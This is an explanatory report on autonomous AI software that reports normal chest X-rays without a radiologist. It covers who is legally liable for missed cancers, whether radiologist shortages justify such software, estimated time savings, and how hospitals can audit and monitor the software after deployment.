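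English law has a precedent for strict treatment of normal results. In 1999, the Court of Appeal upheld findings of negligence over three women's cervical smears that screeners had wrongly reported as negative. The expert witnesses had agreed that screeners should give a negative result only if they had no doubt. A patient could argue that software that issues normal reports should meet the same standard. The hospital could reply that the case involved screeners who overlooked signs they should have questioned, whereas software may give a low score to a lump it can't detect at all.

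### The GP's part

A normal chest X-ray doesn't rule out lung cancer, so a GP who ignores a smoker's cough that continues for months afterwards may be negligent, whether or not a radiologist signed the report. The patient would have to show that a competent GP would have requested a CT scan or referred them to a specialist, and that this would have led to treatment in time.

The GP could reasonably say that a specialist's normal report had reassured them. That defence is weaker if the GP knew that software had written the report without access to the X-ray request, because the GP was then the only doctor who had considered the X-ray result and the symptoms together. If the hospital hadn't labelled the report as AI-generated, the GP had no reason to be more cautious, and more of the responsibility should fall on the hospital.

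### Europe's new product liability rules

Under product liability, unlike negligence, the patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces EU rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet. The patient must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link between the two.

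Courts can make this proof easier. If the patient's claim is plausible, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence, and the court will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court will also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the case is too complex to prove in the usual way, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and patients don't have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can contest any of these presumptions.

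The hardest question is whether one missed cancer makes the software defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The manufacturer could argue that no test finds every cancer and that the software performed as well as the manufacturer had stated in its instructions. The patient could reply that the software's whole purpose was to pass doubtful X-rays to a radiologist, and courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. The patient's argument would be much stronger if experts agreed that any radiologist would have seen the cancer.

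Courts also consider how a company presents its product, including in its advertising. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* says ChestLink has to be "sure that the patient is healthy without any doubt". A patient's lawyer could quote that against the company. A warning that the software misses some cancers wouldn't by itself excuse an otherwise defective product.

The directive could also change claims over AI drafts. If defective software and a careless radiologist both contribute to the harm, the radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. Under the directive, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes a machine operator makes after losing concentration. By analogy, a manufacturer should expect some radiologists to sign fluent drafts without checking them properly.

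A hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into service. Raising the operating threshold far beyond the range in the instructions might count as a substantial modification, because it increases the risk. Companies or hospitals that develop software for their own use also meet the definition of a manufacturer, though it is less clear how the rules would apply to a public hospital that isn't acting commercially.

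Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A copy of ChestLink that a hospital already uses would probably stay under the 1985 rules unless an update substantially changed it. Patients normally have three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. The final limit is ten years from the product's release, or 25 if the injury is slow to appear.

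The directive doesn't help patients prove that a hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made some claims based on fault easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted new liability rules, while the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough. For now, a patient who says that a hospital monitored its software badly has to rely on national law.

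Great Britain isn't adopting the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes manufacturers liable without fault, but it is uncertain whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. American courts are divided on that question. A manufacturer in the US may have a stronger defence if its device has FDA premarket approval, which blocks many claims under state law.

### What instructions, contracts and insurance say

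Nash and colleagues report that instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the healthcare professional responsible for all resulting decisions. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Shifting Liability*, advises manufacturers to say that a physician should review every AI decision. Such wording suits a drafting product but makes no sense for an autonomous one, because the manufacturer sells it to report X-rays without a radiologist's review.

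Oxipit hadn't published ChestLink's full instructions when Hardian Health reviewed the product in 2022. Hardian Health assumed Oxipit was ready to accept full liability for harm, but cited no contract or company statement saying so. The EU certificate doesn't settle the matter either. Device law requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the product's risk and the company's size, but sets no fixed sum.

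A contract can determine whether the hospital or the manufacturer pays in the end. Suppose a hospital pays £500,000 to the smoker's family, and its contract limits the manufacturer's liability to one year's fees of £30,000. Unless the contract makes an exception for injuries to patients, the hospital may have to bear the other £470,000. Under the new directive, such a limit cannot reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient directly. A hospital buying autonomous software should ask for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover its losses from claims, and for proof that the manufacturer has enough insurance to honour it.

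The American Medical Association wants manufacturers of autonomous AI to accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry suitable insurance. Its policy, reproduced in *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026), also opposes contracts that stop users from disclosing an AI system's flaws. The policy has no legal force, and it protects the association's own members. But Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye-screening software described earlier, has welcomed it.

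Insurance also affects the consequences of liability for an individual radiologist. In England, a patient normally sues the NHS trust, and a state-run scheme pays for negligence by the trust's staff. American radiologists usually have malpractice insurance, but a claim can still damage their reputation and raise their premiums. Bettelheim (2026) reported in November that American doctors were seeking legal protection, in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*.

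### Does signing make radiologists scapegoats?

Legal liability determines who pays, which may not be who deserves blame. An NHS trust pays for a careless radiologist's mistake, and a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect it took every reasonable precaution to avoid. Professional responsibility means having to justify one's work to patients, colleagues and a regulator. Moral responsibility depends on what people knew and what they could have done differently.

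The people who choose the software's operating threshold can be morally responsible for its mistakes, although the software itself can't. They know that some patients will be wrongly told their X-ray is normal, even if they don't know which ones. Accepting that risk may be justified if the software helps many other patients, but they still owe those who are wrongly reassured an honest explanation. There is also a good moral case for compensating those patients, even if nobody was negligent.

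Draft reporting raises the opposite worry, that a radiologist takes the blame for other people's decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a hospital gives a radiologist 200 drafts to sign in two hours, the radiologist has 36 seconds to open each image, check it and correct the text. If the radiologist misses the smoker's lump, the signature makes the error look like the radiologist's alone, although the hospital set the pace and the manufacturer's software wrote the draft.

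*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European Society of Radiology survey, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when AI caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Supporters of sign-off can reply that a radiologist who hasn't had time to check a report can refuse to sign it. Removing the radiologist's responsibility would also remove a strong reason to look carefully, and the patient would lose the one person with both the training and the authority to stop the error. This is a good reason to keep radiologists responsible for reports they had a fair chance to check. It is less convincing if they would lose their jobs for refusing to sign, or if refusing would leave urgent patients waiting.

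In that situation, the hospital should bear most of the responsibility, because it controls the workload. The American Medical Association similarly says that an organisation should bear the liability if it requires doctors to use AI in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk. Courts can already find a hospital negligent for running an unsafe system, but the patient needs evidence of how the system worked. Hospitals that use drafts should therefore record how much time they allow for each report and how long the radiologist takes.

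## Does the shortage of radiologists justify autonomy?

Britain has too few radiologists, but autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays would do little to solve this, because most of the growth in radiologists' work comes from CT and MRI scans. The shortage is a better argument for autonomy in screening programmes, where software can clear a large share of the X-rays as normal, and in places where no radiologist would otherwise read them.

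Nash and colleagues make the usual case for autonomy, which has four premises:

1. Reports are late.
2. Delay harms patients.
3. Normal X-rays take up radiologists' scarce time.
4. Software can remove those X-rays safely.

The evidence for the fourth premise is much better for healthy people having check-ups than for hospital patients. The other three premises are only partly true of chest X-rays.

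### The latest figures

According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, the UK needs another 2,313 full-time radiologists, a shortfall of 32%. The college expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030. It campaigns for more posts and uses its own definition of a shortfall, but other figures also suggest a shortage. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, while the EU average is 12.7. The shortfall varies by region, from 16% in south-east Scotland to 50% in the north of Scotland.

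Annual CT scans in England rose from 3.5 million in 2012/13 to 8.3 million in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2024/25* (2025). X-rays of all kinds rose by only 11%, to 23.5 million. The median time from X-ray to report was one day in each of those years.

A median can hide long delays for some patients. The Royal College of Radiologists' *NHS spent record £1.4bn on short-term fixes to radiologist shortage* reports that 940,900 results in England took more than a month in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024. That is 1.9% of the 50.7 million imaging tests NHS England recorded that year, against a target of zero. CT, MRI and other complex scans made up nearly half of the late reports in 2024/25. The college gives no separate figure for chest X-rays.

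In the United States, the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute studies how long Medicare outpatients' scans wait for a radiologist. Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits* gives an average of 2.2 hours in 2014 and 4.6 hours in 2023. By 2024 the wait was 177% longer than in 2014, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*, which works out at about six hours. (AuntMinnie puts the rise in 2024 alone at 33.4%, while Imaging Technology News (2026) puts it at 27%.)

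Waits for X-rays grew faster in 2024 than waits for CT or MRI. The researchers suggest the reason is that radiologists read CT and MRI scans first, partly because the payment system favours those scans. X-ray waits are growing quickly, but an average wait of six hours is a weak reason to stop having a radiologist read the image.

### Two older figures still in use

In April 2026, Nash and colleagues cited a 30% shortfall of radiologists and 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. The 30% comes from the Royal College of Radiologists' census for 2023, which found a shortfall of 1,962 radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Wake-up call sounded on U.K. radiology workforce crisis*. But Nash and colleagues named the college's *Clinical radiology UK workforce census 2015 report* (2016) as their source. The college put the shortfall at 29% for 2024 and now puts it at 32%, though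 changes in its method make the years hard to compare.

The 330,000 figure is more than a decade old. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR: Patients are waiting longer for imaging results* describes the college's February 2015 survey, which 71% of hospital trusts answered. The trusts reported 257,158 delayed X-rays of all body parts and about 6,000 delayed CT and MRI scans. From this the college estimated that more than 330,000 patients in England could be waiting for imaging results of any kind. A year later its estimate had fallen to 230,000, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR: U.K. patients still waiting for imaging results*. But articles about AI kept citing the older number, and Dinerstein, in *I'm Reading As Fast As I Can*, changed it to more than 300,000 chest X-rays.

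The old and new figures also measure different things. The 2015 survey estimated how many patients were waiting on a given day, while the 940,900 is the number of late reports in a year. The two are related:

number waiting over a month = late reports per year × average time past the one-month mark, in years

If the late reports of 2025 were on average two weeks past the mark, about 36,000 patients would have been waiting at any one time. For the number to reach 330,000, the average would have to be about 18 weeks. (This leaves out images that nobody ever reports.)

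### Does a backlog require autonomy?

Delays harm some patients. In the 2025 census, 79% of the doctors who run radiology departments knew of patients whose condition had worsened because staff shortages caused delays. The college also cites research showing that, in some settings, each month's delay in cancer treatment raises the risk of death by about 10%. These figures cover all imaging, and the first relies on the judgement of people who want more staff. Still, a late report on a chest X-ray that shows cancer is dangerous.

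Autonomous software reports the normal X-rays, so it helps a patient with cancer only by shortening the queue. A hospital can get the same benefit by reordering the queue. Suppose a radiologist has a backlog of 1,000 X-rays and reads 100 a day, and software classifies 150 as normal. If the software reports those 150 on its own, the radiologist finishes the other 850 in eight and a half days. If the radiologist instead reads the 850 first and the 150 afterwards, patients with suspicious X-rays wait no longer than they would with autonomous reporting, and a radiologist still reads every image.

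The difference is the day and a half that the radiologist spends on the last 150 X-rays. In a hospital with a temporary backlog, that time is well worth spending for a second chance to find missed disease. But if more X-rays arrive each week than the radiologists can read, those at the bottom of the list may never get a report. Such a hospital needs more reading time as well as a better reading order, so the case for autonomy there depends mainly on how much time it would free.

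### An example with 100,000 chest X-rays

Suppose a large group of hospitals takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, and a radiologist spends an average of two minutes on each. That is 3,333 hours of work. The share of this time that autonomous reporting saves is:

share of time saved = yield × (minutes per cleared X-ray ÷ average minutes per X-ray)

The time saved depends heavily on how many minutes radiologists spend on each cleared X-ray. Schalekamp and colleagues point out that radiologists read chest X-rays quickly, and normal ones faster still, so the saving may be smaller than the yield suggests. In the Singapore study, though, the median reading time without AI was two minutes both for all X-rays and for those the software classed as normal. The table therefore includes three possible times for the cleared X-rays and keeps the total at 3,333 hours.

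The yields roughly match those of ChestLink in Denmark (8%), Lunit's software in the Netherlands (15%) and the software in the Korean health-check study (43%). The savings from drafts are those measured at Northwestern Medicine (15.5%) and in the Chinese trial (18%).

| | Hours saved if cleared X-rays take 2 minutes | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports 8% alone | 267 | 133 | 67 |
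| Software reports 15% alone | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Software reports 43% alone | 1,433 | 717 | 358 |
| Drafts save 15.5% of reading time | 517 | 517 | 517 |
| Drafts save 18% of reading time | 600 | 600 | 600 |

At a yield of 8% or 15%, drafts save more time than autonomy in every column. At 43%, autonomy saves more unless the cleared X-rays take only 30 seconds each. If drafts save 15.5%, autonomy saves more only when its yield is above 15.5% for cleared X-rays that take two minutes each, 31% for one minute, and 62% for 30 seconds. ChestLink's yields in Denmark, Britain and Finland were between 8.5% and 18%, so it would save more time than drafts only in Finnish primary care, and only if normal X-rays took about as long to read as the rest.

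In Harrison.ai's pilot, drafts cut reporting time by 49%. That reduction would save 1,633 hours, more than any autonomous option in the table. But the result is the company's own, and a hospital shouldn't count time that radiologists save by searching the image less carefully.

A hospital could use both methods. If software reported 15% of the X-rays alone, saving one minute each, and drafts cut the remaining reading time by 15.5%, the hospital would save about 728 hours in total.

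The error rates from the same studies also support autonomy for healthy people. At the Danish rate, about 615 of 8,000 autonomous normal reports would miss a finding, usually a trivial one. At the Dutch rate, about 720 of 15,000 would miss something at least clinically relevant. At the Korean rate, about 300 of 43,000 would miss an abnormality of any kind.

None of these savings would end the shortage. According to the census, radiologists spend an estimated 48% of their time reporting, which is about 850 hours a year for someone with a full-time contract who works 42 weeks. The 250 hours in the middle of the table therefore equal the reporting that about 0.3 of a full-time radiologist does in a year. The college's figures imply an average salary of about £119,000, so this time is worth about £35,000 a year, and the hospital has to pay for the software and for checking its reports out of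 that.

Even if software reported all of England's 8.0 million annual chest X-rays, normal and abnormal, it would free the reporting time of only about 310 radiologists, roughly a seventh of the UK shortage. If each X-ray took three minutes to report, the share would be about a fifth. The actual saving would be smaller because radiographers already report many of these X-rays.

### How Moscow calculated its saving

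The largest published saving comes from the Moscow screening study, in which Vasilev and colleagues report that autonomous sorting reduced costs by 43.7% over five months. They compared the cost of reporting each X-ray with and without autonomous sorting, and included the cost of buying and maintaining the AI.

This is a share of the cost of reading screening X-rays, not of the whole programme. It is also hypothetical, because Moscow's radiologists still reported every X-ray. The description of the calculation doesn't mention the costs of treating missed disease late, compensating patients or having radiologists check a sample of the cleared X-rays.

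Vasilev and colleagues expect the saving to fall by only 3.3 percentage points, to 40.4%, if two AI systems check each X-ray. Because the second system doubles the AI fee, this implies that one system costs about 3% as much as ordinary reading. But the projection doesn't seem to include the 15% to 20% loss of efficiency that Bazhin and colleagues expected from a second system. That loss would reduce the yield from about 55% to between 44% and 47% and lower the saving by several more percentage points.

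A hospital can't expect a saving like Moscow's. If its software cost the same 3% of reading costs but reported only 8% of X-rays without a radiologist, the hospital would save at most about 5% of those costs, before paying for any checks.

### Where no radiologist would read the X-ray

Some X-rays in England already go without a radiologist's report. HSJ, a magazine about the health service, reported that about 10% of scans in 2016–17 were "auto reported". This didn't involve AI; the image, usually an X-ray, went straight to the clinician who had requested it. In 2018 the Care Quality Commission warned that clinicians without specialist training might be examining some X-rays. For those patients, AI would add a reading rather than replace a radiologist's. But it could provide that reading as advice to the clinician, without issuing the final report.

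Countries with far fewer radiologists face this problem on a larger scale. India has about one radiologist per 100,000 people by common estimates, a tenth of the British figure, and many work in big cities. For patients outside the cities, the alternative to software may be no specialist reading.

There is a precedent for relying on software where radiologists are scarce. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended software as an alternative to human readers for detecting tuberculosis on screening chest X-rays of people aged 15 or over. But this software looks for only one disease, and the people it flags then have a laboratory test.

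A severe shortage also doesn't make poor software safe. The system that Subramanian and colleagues tested in India missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Finding the other two-thirds could still help patients whose X-rays would otherwise go unread, as long as nobody treats a negative result as proof of health. Clinics could report a negative result as "the software found nothing, and no doctor has read this image", and send the flagged X-rays to a radiologist elsewhere.

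### What would be left for radiologists

Nash and colleagues warn that autonomy could leave radiologists with a list of difficult cases, which could tire them and lead to more mistakes. They also worry that radiologists who rarely see normal X-rays will become less confident about calling an image normal. They suggest taking more frequent breaks and keeping some normal X-rays on the list.

The effect on the radiologists' list depends on how many X-rays the software clears. In the hypothetical hospital where 70% of X-rays are abnormal, clearing 97 of 1,000 raises the abnormal share of the list only to 77%, and radiologists still read 210 of the 300 normal X-rays. In the GP clinic, the abnormal share rises from 20% to 26%. At the visa centres in the Emirates, software cleared more than 70% of the X-rays, but about 95% of those left would still be normal.

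Radiologists would therefore still see plenty of normal X-rays, but only those the software had flagged as suspicious, because it would remove the most obviously normal ones. A radiologist who sees only flagged X-rays might start to distrust ordinary variation or, after many false alarms, stop taking the software's warnings seriously. Nash and colleagues cite no measurements of either effect. In screening, a shorter list might improve accuracy. Vasilev and colleagues argue that reading long runs of normal X-rays makes radiologists more likely to miss abnormal ones.

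Trainees have more to lose, because they need to see many normal chests to learn how much healthy people vary. Nash and colleagues propose showing them selected normal X-rays in teaching sessions, or having them read some of the X-rays the software has cleared. Either would take up some of the time the software saves. In the census, 83% of department heads were already concerned that staff shortages were affecting training, so hospitals may struggle to find that time.

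Draft reporting keeps every X-ray on the reading list, but it can affect training too. A trainee who always starts from a draft gets practice at editing but less practice at searching an unfamiliar image. Hospitals could have trainees write their own report before they see the draft, but that would take up most of the time the draft would save them.

### Other ways to reduce delays

Reporting radiographers are the most direct alternative to autonomous AI in Britain, where they can already legally report chest X-rays. In the census, 70% of the departments that had given more work to other professions or added administrative staff said this had raised productivity, compared with 28% of those that had introduced AI. The 70% figure covers both changes, so it doesn't show how much radiographers alone contributed. Moving them from scanning to reporting could also lengthen waits for scans, which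 already exceeded six weeks for 22% of patients in 2025.

Only 11% of departments in the census used AI to help draft reports, and 24% of those said it had reduced their workload, the highest share for any kind of AI. Unlike the models described here, some of these tools may draft text without interpreting the image.

Outsourcing keeps a human reader but is expensive. British hospitals spent £241 million on it in 2025. Quality is also a concern for 86% of department heads. Outsourcing adds fewer readers than it seems to, because about three in ten NHS radiologists do some work for the outsourcing companies. Outsourcing simple scans also leaves a hospital's own radiologists with harder lists and its trainees with fewer suitable cases, as autonomous software might.

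Taking fewer X-rays would save the radiographer's time as well as the radiologist's, and spare patients the radiation. Dinerstein argues that hospitals should start by asking why doctors order so many. The college wants every hospital to have software that advises doctors on which scan, if any, to request. In the example above, preventing 10% of requests would save 333 hours of reading at two minutes each, more than autonomous software with a yield of 8% would save. Preventing requests would be safe only if those patients didn't need an X-ray. A campaign that discouraged GPs from investigating a smoker's cough, for example, would do harm.

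Hiring more radiologists would help with every kind of scan. In 2025 the NHS spent £362 million, including overtime and temporary staff, on work its radiologists couldn't fit into their normal hours. The college calculates that this would pay for 3,033 full-time radiologists, more than the number missing. Each training post had 11 applicants in 2025, but training takes nearly six years on average, so new trainees can't clear today's backlog.

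Some qualified radiologists are available sooner. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze. One radiologist who passed the final exams that March told the college that finding a job took until December because hospitals kept cancelling posts for lack of money.

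## How is a system checked when nobody reads its reports?

When radiologists correct AI drafts, their corrections provide evidence of the AI's errors. A hospital that uses autonomous reporting loses this evidence. An incorrect normal report looks just like a correct one until the patient returns, someone complains or a later scan shows the disease.

Radiologists' edits to AI drafts are imperfect evidence of the software's accuracy. Many edits only change the style, and if radiologists start signing drafts without checking them, the number of edits falls and the software seems to improve. But a hospital can count how often radiologists add a nodule to a draft or delete a mention of fluid without paying anyone to do extra reading.

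Nash and colleagues point out that departments can't run their usual discrepancy audits on X-rays that no radiologist has read. The example audit in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), for software that detects air around the lung, shows why. In the simple version, staff review the X-rays that the software flagged, which would never include one it had wrongly reported as normal. In the thorough version, they compare the software's results with radiologists' reports, which wouldn't exist for X-rays the software had cleared.

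### Why a safe system can become unsafe

Software can get worse at a hospital even if nobody changes it, because of drift. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) present the views of an expert group hosted by the MHRA and divide drift into changes in the images or patients, changes in how common a disease is, and changes in the correct answer for the same image. The last kind would occur if a hospital decided to follow up small nodules it used to ignore, because some reports that were previously acceptable would now be misses.

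Changes to imaging equipment can greatly affect an AI tool's results. After a software update to one mammography system, an AI tool flagged three times as many breast X-rays as before, nearly half of the total, until its threshold was reset. An increase that large is hard to miss. But if an update to a chest X-ray machine made disease look fainter, the AI would report more X-rays as normal and radiologists would have less work, so they might not notice a problem.

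### What each check can find

| Check | Earliest warning | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Second algorithm | Minutes | Abnormalities that both systems miss |
| Alarm on the share of X-rays cleared | Days | Rare misses |
| Review requested by a doctor | Hours to months | Errors in patients who seem well |
| Random rereading by radiologists | Days to months | Rare misses, if the sample is small |
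| Later CT scans | Days to years | Disease in patients who never have a CT scan |
| Cancer registry | Months to years | Everything except cancer |

An alarm on the share of X-rays cleared is easy to run because nobody needs to know which reports are right. In the invented GP clinic, the software clears 242 of every 1,000 X-rays, and chance alone would usually keep that number between about 215 and 269, so a jump to 300 would stand out. But if the software stopped detecting nodules behind the heart and missed seven patients per 1,000 instead of two, the number cleared would rise only to 247, which is well within that range.

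A cumulative sum chart detects small, lasting changes sooner by adding up each day's excess:

total today = the larger of 0 and (total yesterday + share cleared today − usual share − allowance)

Suppose a hospital network takes 1,000 X-rays a day, usually clears 24% of them, and allows one percentage point for chance. If the share cleared rises to 27%, the total grows by about two points a day, and an alarm set at ten points goes off after about five days. The five missed nodules would add only half a point a day, which is less than the allowance, so they would rarely set off the alarm.

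A second algorithm can check every cleared X-ray immediately, but in the Moscow experiment it caught only 32% of the misses. It may catch even fewer if both products come from the same company. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*, a clinic in Kaunas uses ChestLink and also double-reads X-rays with ChestEye Quality. Oxipit built both on its ChestEye software, so they may well miss the same things. ChestEye Quality is probably more useful for checking radiologists. Oxipit says it found a nodule and some subtle fractures that radiologists at Leiden University Medical Centre had missed.

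Doctors can catch errors by requesting a review when a normal report doesn't fit the patient's symptoms. But a GP who is reassured by the report has no reason to ask, and other staff may assume that the software will catch any problem. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a radiographer notices a bleed on a child's brain scan but doesn't raise the alarm, expecting the triage software to do so, even though it wasn't designed for children. Nash and colleagues also doubt that formal incident reports would be enough, because people report few problems with medical devices.

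The college considers laboratory results or the patient's final outcome the ideal standard for an audit. A hospital could search its records each week for patients whose X-ray the software alone had reported as normal, but whose CT scan within the next three months showed a mass. A radiologist would then check whether the mass was visible on the X-ray. Such searches can reveal abnormalities that both the software and a radiologist rereading the X-ray would miss, but often too late to help the patient. A hospital that relied on a cancer registry might not learn of a problem for more than a year, the typical delay in Quekel's study.

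### How many X-rays should radiologists reread?

Random rereading is the only one of these checks that directly estimates the false omission rate. If a share *p* of the normal reports contain a miss, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the British ChestLink study, 0.15% of the normal reports missed something significant. At that rate, a radiologist who reread 100 X-rays would have only a 14% chance of finding a significant miss. About 2,000 rereadings would give a 95% chance. If the radiologist recognised only 70% of the misses, reaching that chance would take about 2,850.

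A single miss doesn't show whether the software has become worse. In 2,000 rereadings, a hospital should expect three significant misses at a rate of 0.15% and six if the rate doubles. If it suspends the software whenever an audit finds seven or more, an unchanged rate would trigger a suspension in about 3% of audits, but a doubled rate would be detected only 39% of the time. With 6,000 rereadings and suspension at 15 or more misses, the hospital would detect the doubling about 79% of the time.

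These audits use up much of the time the software saves. Suppose a hospital group takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, and the software reports 12% of them without a radiologist, as in the British study. If a radiologist would have spent one minute on each of those 12,000 X-rays, the software saves 200 hours a year before the audits.

| X-rays reread each year | Hours spent | Hours still saved |
|---|---|---|
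| 2,000 | 33 | 167 |
| 2,000, each by two radiologists | 67 | 133 |
| 6,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2,000 every three months | 133 | 67 |

Smaller hospitals have a harder choice. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and Oxipit says ChestLink could report 15% to 20% of them. That is 3,450 to 4,600 normal reports a year, so rereading 2,000 would cancel roughly half the saving, and 6,000 would take more than a year to accumulate. Hospitals that use the same product could pool their audits, but the combined results might not show a fault at one hospital.

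A hospital could find more misses per hour by rereading X-rays that scored just below the operating threshold. It would still need a random sample, because some abnormalities get very low scores. Radiologists should receive the sampled X-rays unlabelled and mixed in with their ordinary work, to avoid automation bias.

### The audit of ChestLink in Birmingham

A medical algorithmic audit looks for patterns in an AI system's errors, such as a type of disease or patient it handles badly, and examines the harm those errors could cause. University Hospital Birmingham has used this approach with ChestLink. The audit lead, radiologist Aditya Kale, describes the work in *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview on the website of ChestLink's manufacturer, Oxipit.

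The team collected nearly 200,000 chest X-rays from 2018, of which 140,000 were suitable for ChestLink. Just over 63,000 of those were normal, and ChestLink cleared just under 15,000 of the normal ones. Kale puts the saving at 10.5% of the workload, counting only the suitable X-rays, which is about 7.5% of all the chest X-rays.

ChestLink and the original reports disagreed in 4% of cases, and this fell to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed those cases. It isn't clear what the 1% is a share of. If it is the normal reports, ChestLink made about 150 errors. If it is the roughly 77,000 abnormal X-rays, as Kale's wording suggests, ChestLink made about 770 errors, and around 5% of its normal reports were wrong. The Birmingham team's conference presentation, which AuntMinnie describes, covered a smaller set of 82,761 reports and gave a much lower rate of significant misses, 0.15%. The 1%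 may include confirmed findings that were too minor to matter.

An audit of old X-rays has an advantage over a live one because the hospital already knows what happened to the patients. Kale's team was still using the patients' records to work out what harm ChestLink's misses would have caused. But X-rays from 2018 can't show how ChestLink performs with newer equipment or a different mix of patients. Kale thought going straight to full live use might be too big a step, and wanted ChestLink to run in the background first.

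### Vara's automatic return to radiologists

The most developed monitoring system with a public description is Vara's ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), which is for mammograms. It sets the operating threshold for each screening site. Vara says ATMON also tracks changes in mammography equipment, system faults, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, ATMON sends all of the site's mammograms back to radiologists. Vara has tracked every case since its first clinical use in 2019 and now offers ATMON to customers who don't use autonomous reporting.

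ATMON should catch a sudden equipment problem quickly but would probably be much slower to detect a modest rise in missed cancers. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month and finds 6.7 cancers per 1,000, the rate with AI support in Vara's large German study. It would expect to find about 161 cancers a year. If the software caused 10% of these to be missed, the site would find about 145, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Vara hasn't published ATMON's limits or said how often a site has crossed them, so outsiders can't judge how sensitive the system is.

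A chest X-ray version would be harder to build because breast screening looks for one disease, confirms it with a biopsy and invites the same women back.

### Where is autonomous reporting in use?

ChestLink's certificate has not led to many documented cases of hospitals issuing reports without a radiologist. In 2022 Oxipit's chief executive at the time expected fully autonomous use to start in early 2023, according to DOTmed. Most of the sites with public descriptions still keep a person involved or leave this unclear:

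| Site | Software | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow's public clinics | Russian products | Normal reports reportedly go straight to the patient's record |
| Kaunas City Polyclinic, Lithuania | ChestLink | Sorts X-rays from preventive check-ups; unclear whether a radiologist also reads the normal ones |
| Leiden University Medical Centre, Netherlands | ChestLink | Tested on about 20,000 X-rays; a doctor still has to approve the results |
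| Vestre Viken, Norway | ChestLink | A pilot announced in June 2025, with preliminary reports for radiologists |
| German Medical Institute, Cyprus | Oxipit's chest X-ray suite | Chosen for "semi-autonomous" reporting |

Moscow has the clearest public claim to large-scale autonomous use. According to HealthManagement (2026), this began in May 2024, after a decree by the mayor. When the software classifies an X-ray as normal, the report goes directly into the electronic record, where the doctor and patient can see it. A radiologist reports the other X-rays within 24 hours.

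That account conflicts with the Moscow screening study, which began the same month. According to Bazhin and colleagues, radiologists in the study still reported every X-ray. Moscow may have begun live use after the study, or the article may count the study as the start. If radiologists have since stopped reading the cleared X-rays, the city has lost the readings that helped researchers find the 411 misses. HealthManagement says accuracy approaches 100% but gives no error count from live use, no audit schedule and no rule for suspending the software.

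Kaunas takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year, enough for a large audit, but there is no published error rate for its use of ChestLink. Legal reasons have kept Leiden from going further. Oxipit cites Dutch medical law and the EU AI Act, though the Act's oversight duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices. Leiden is also running early pilots to see whether radiographers or physician assistants could check the X-rays that ChestLink clears. Oxipit (2025) quotes the leader of the Norwegian project as saying that use without a radiologist's review is a future goal, once the hospital trust has documented its safety.

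Oxipit's description of ChestLink's audits and dashboard gives no error rate at which autonomous reporting should stop. The Royal College of Radiologists says a department could temporarily suspend the software if AI and radiologists disagree more often or if sensitivity falls. The College leaves each department to set the limits and the size of the audits.

Hospitals should set those limits before the system goes live, when nobody yet depends on the time it saves. If the share of X-rays it reports as normal changes suddenly, or the X-ray equipment is updated, radiologists could go back to reading every X-ray until staff have checked a new sample. A hospital also needs a plan for rereading the X-rays that the system reported as normal before anyone noticed the problem.

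Suspending autonomous reporting is realistic only if enough radiologists are available to take the work back. At one minute per X-ray, the hospital group with 12,000 autonomous reports a year would need less than an hour of extra reading each working day. In the Moscow study, the software cleared about 63,000 X-rays a month, which would take radiologists more than 1,000 hours a month to read at the same rate.
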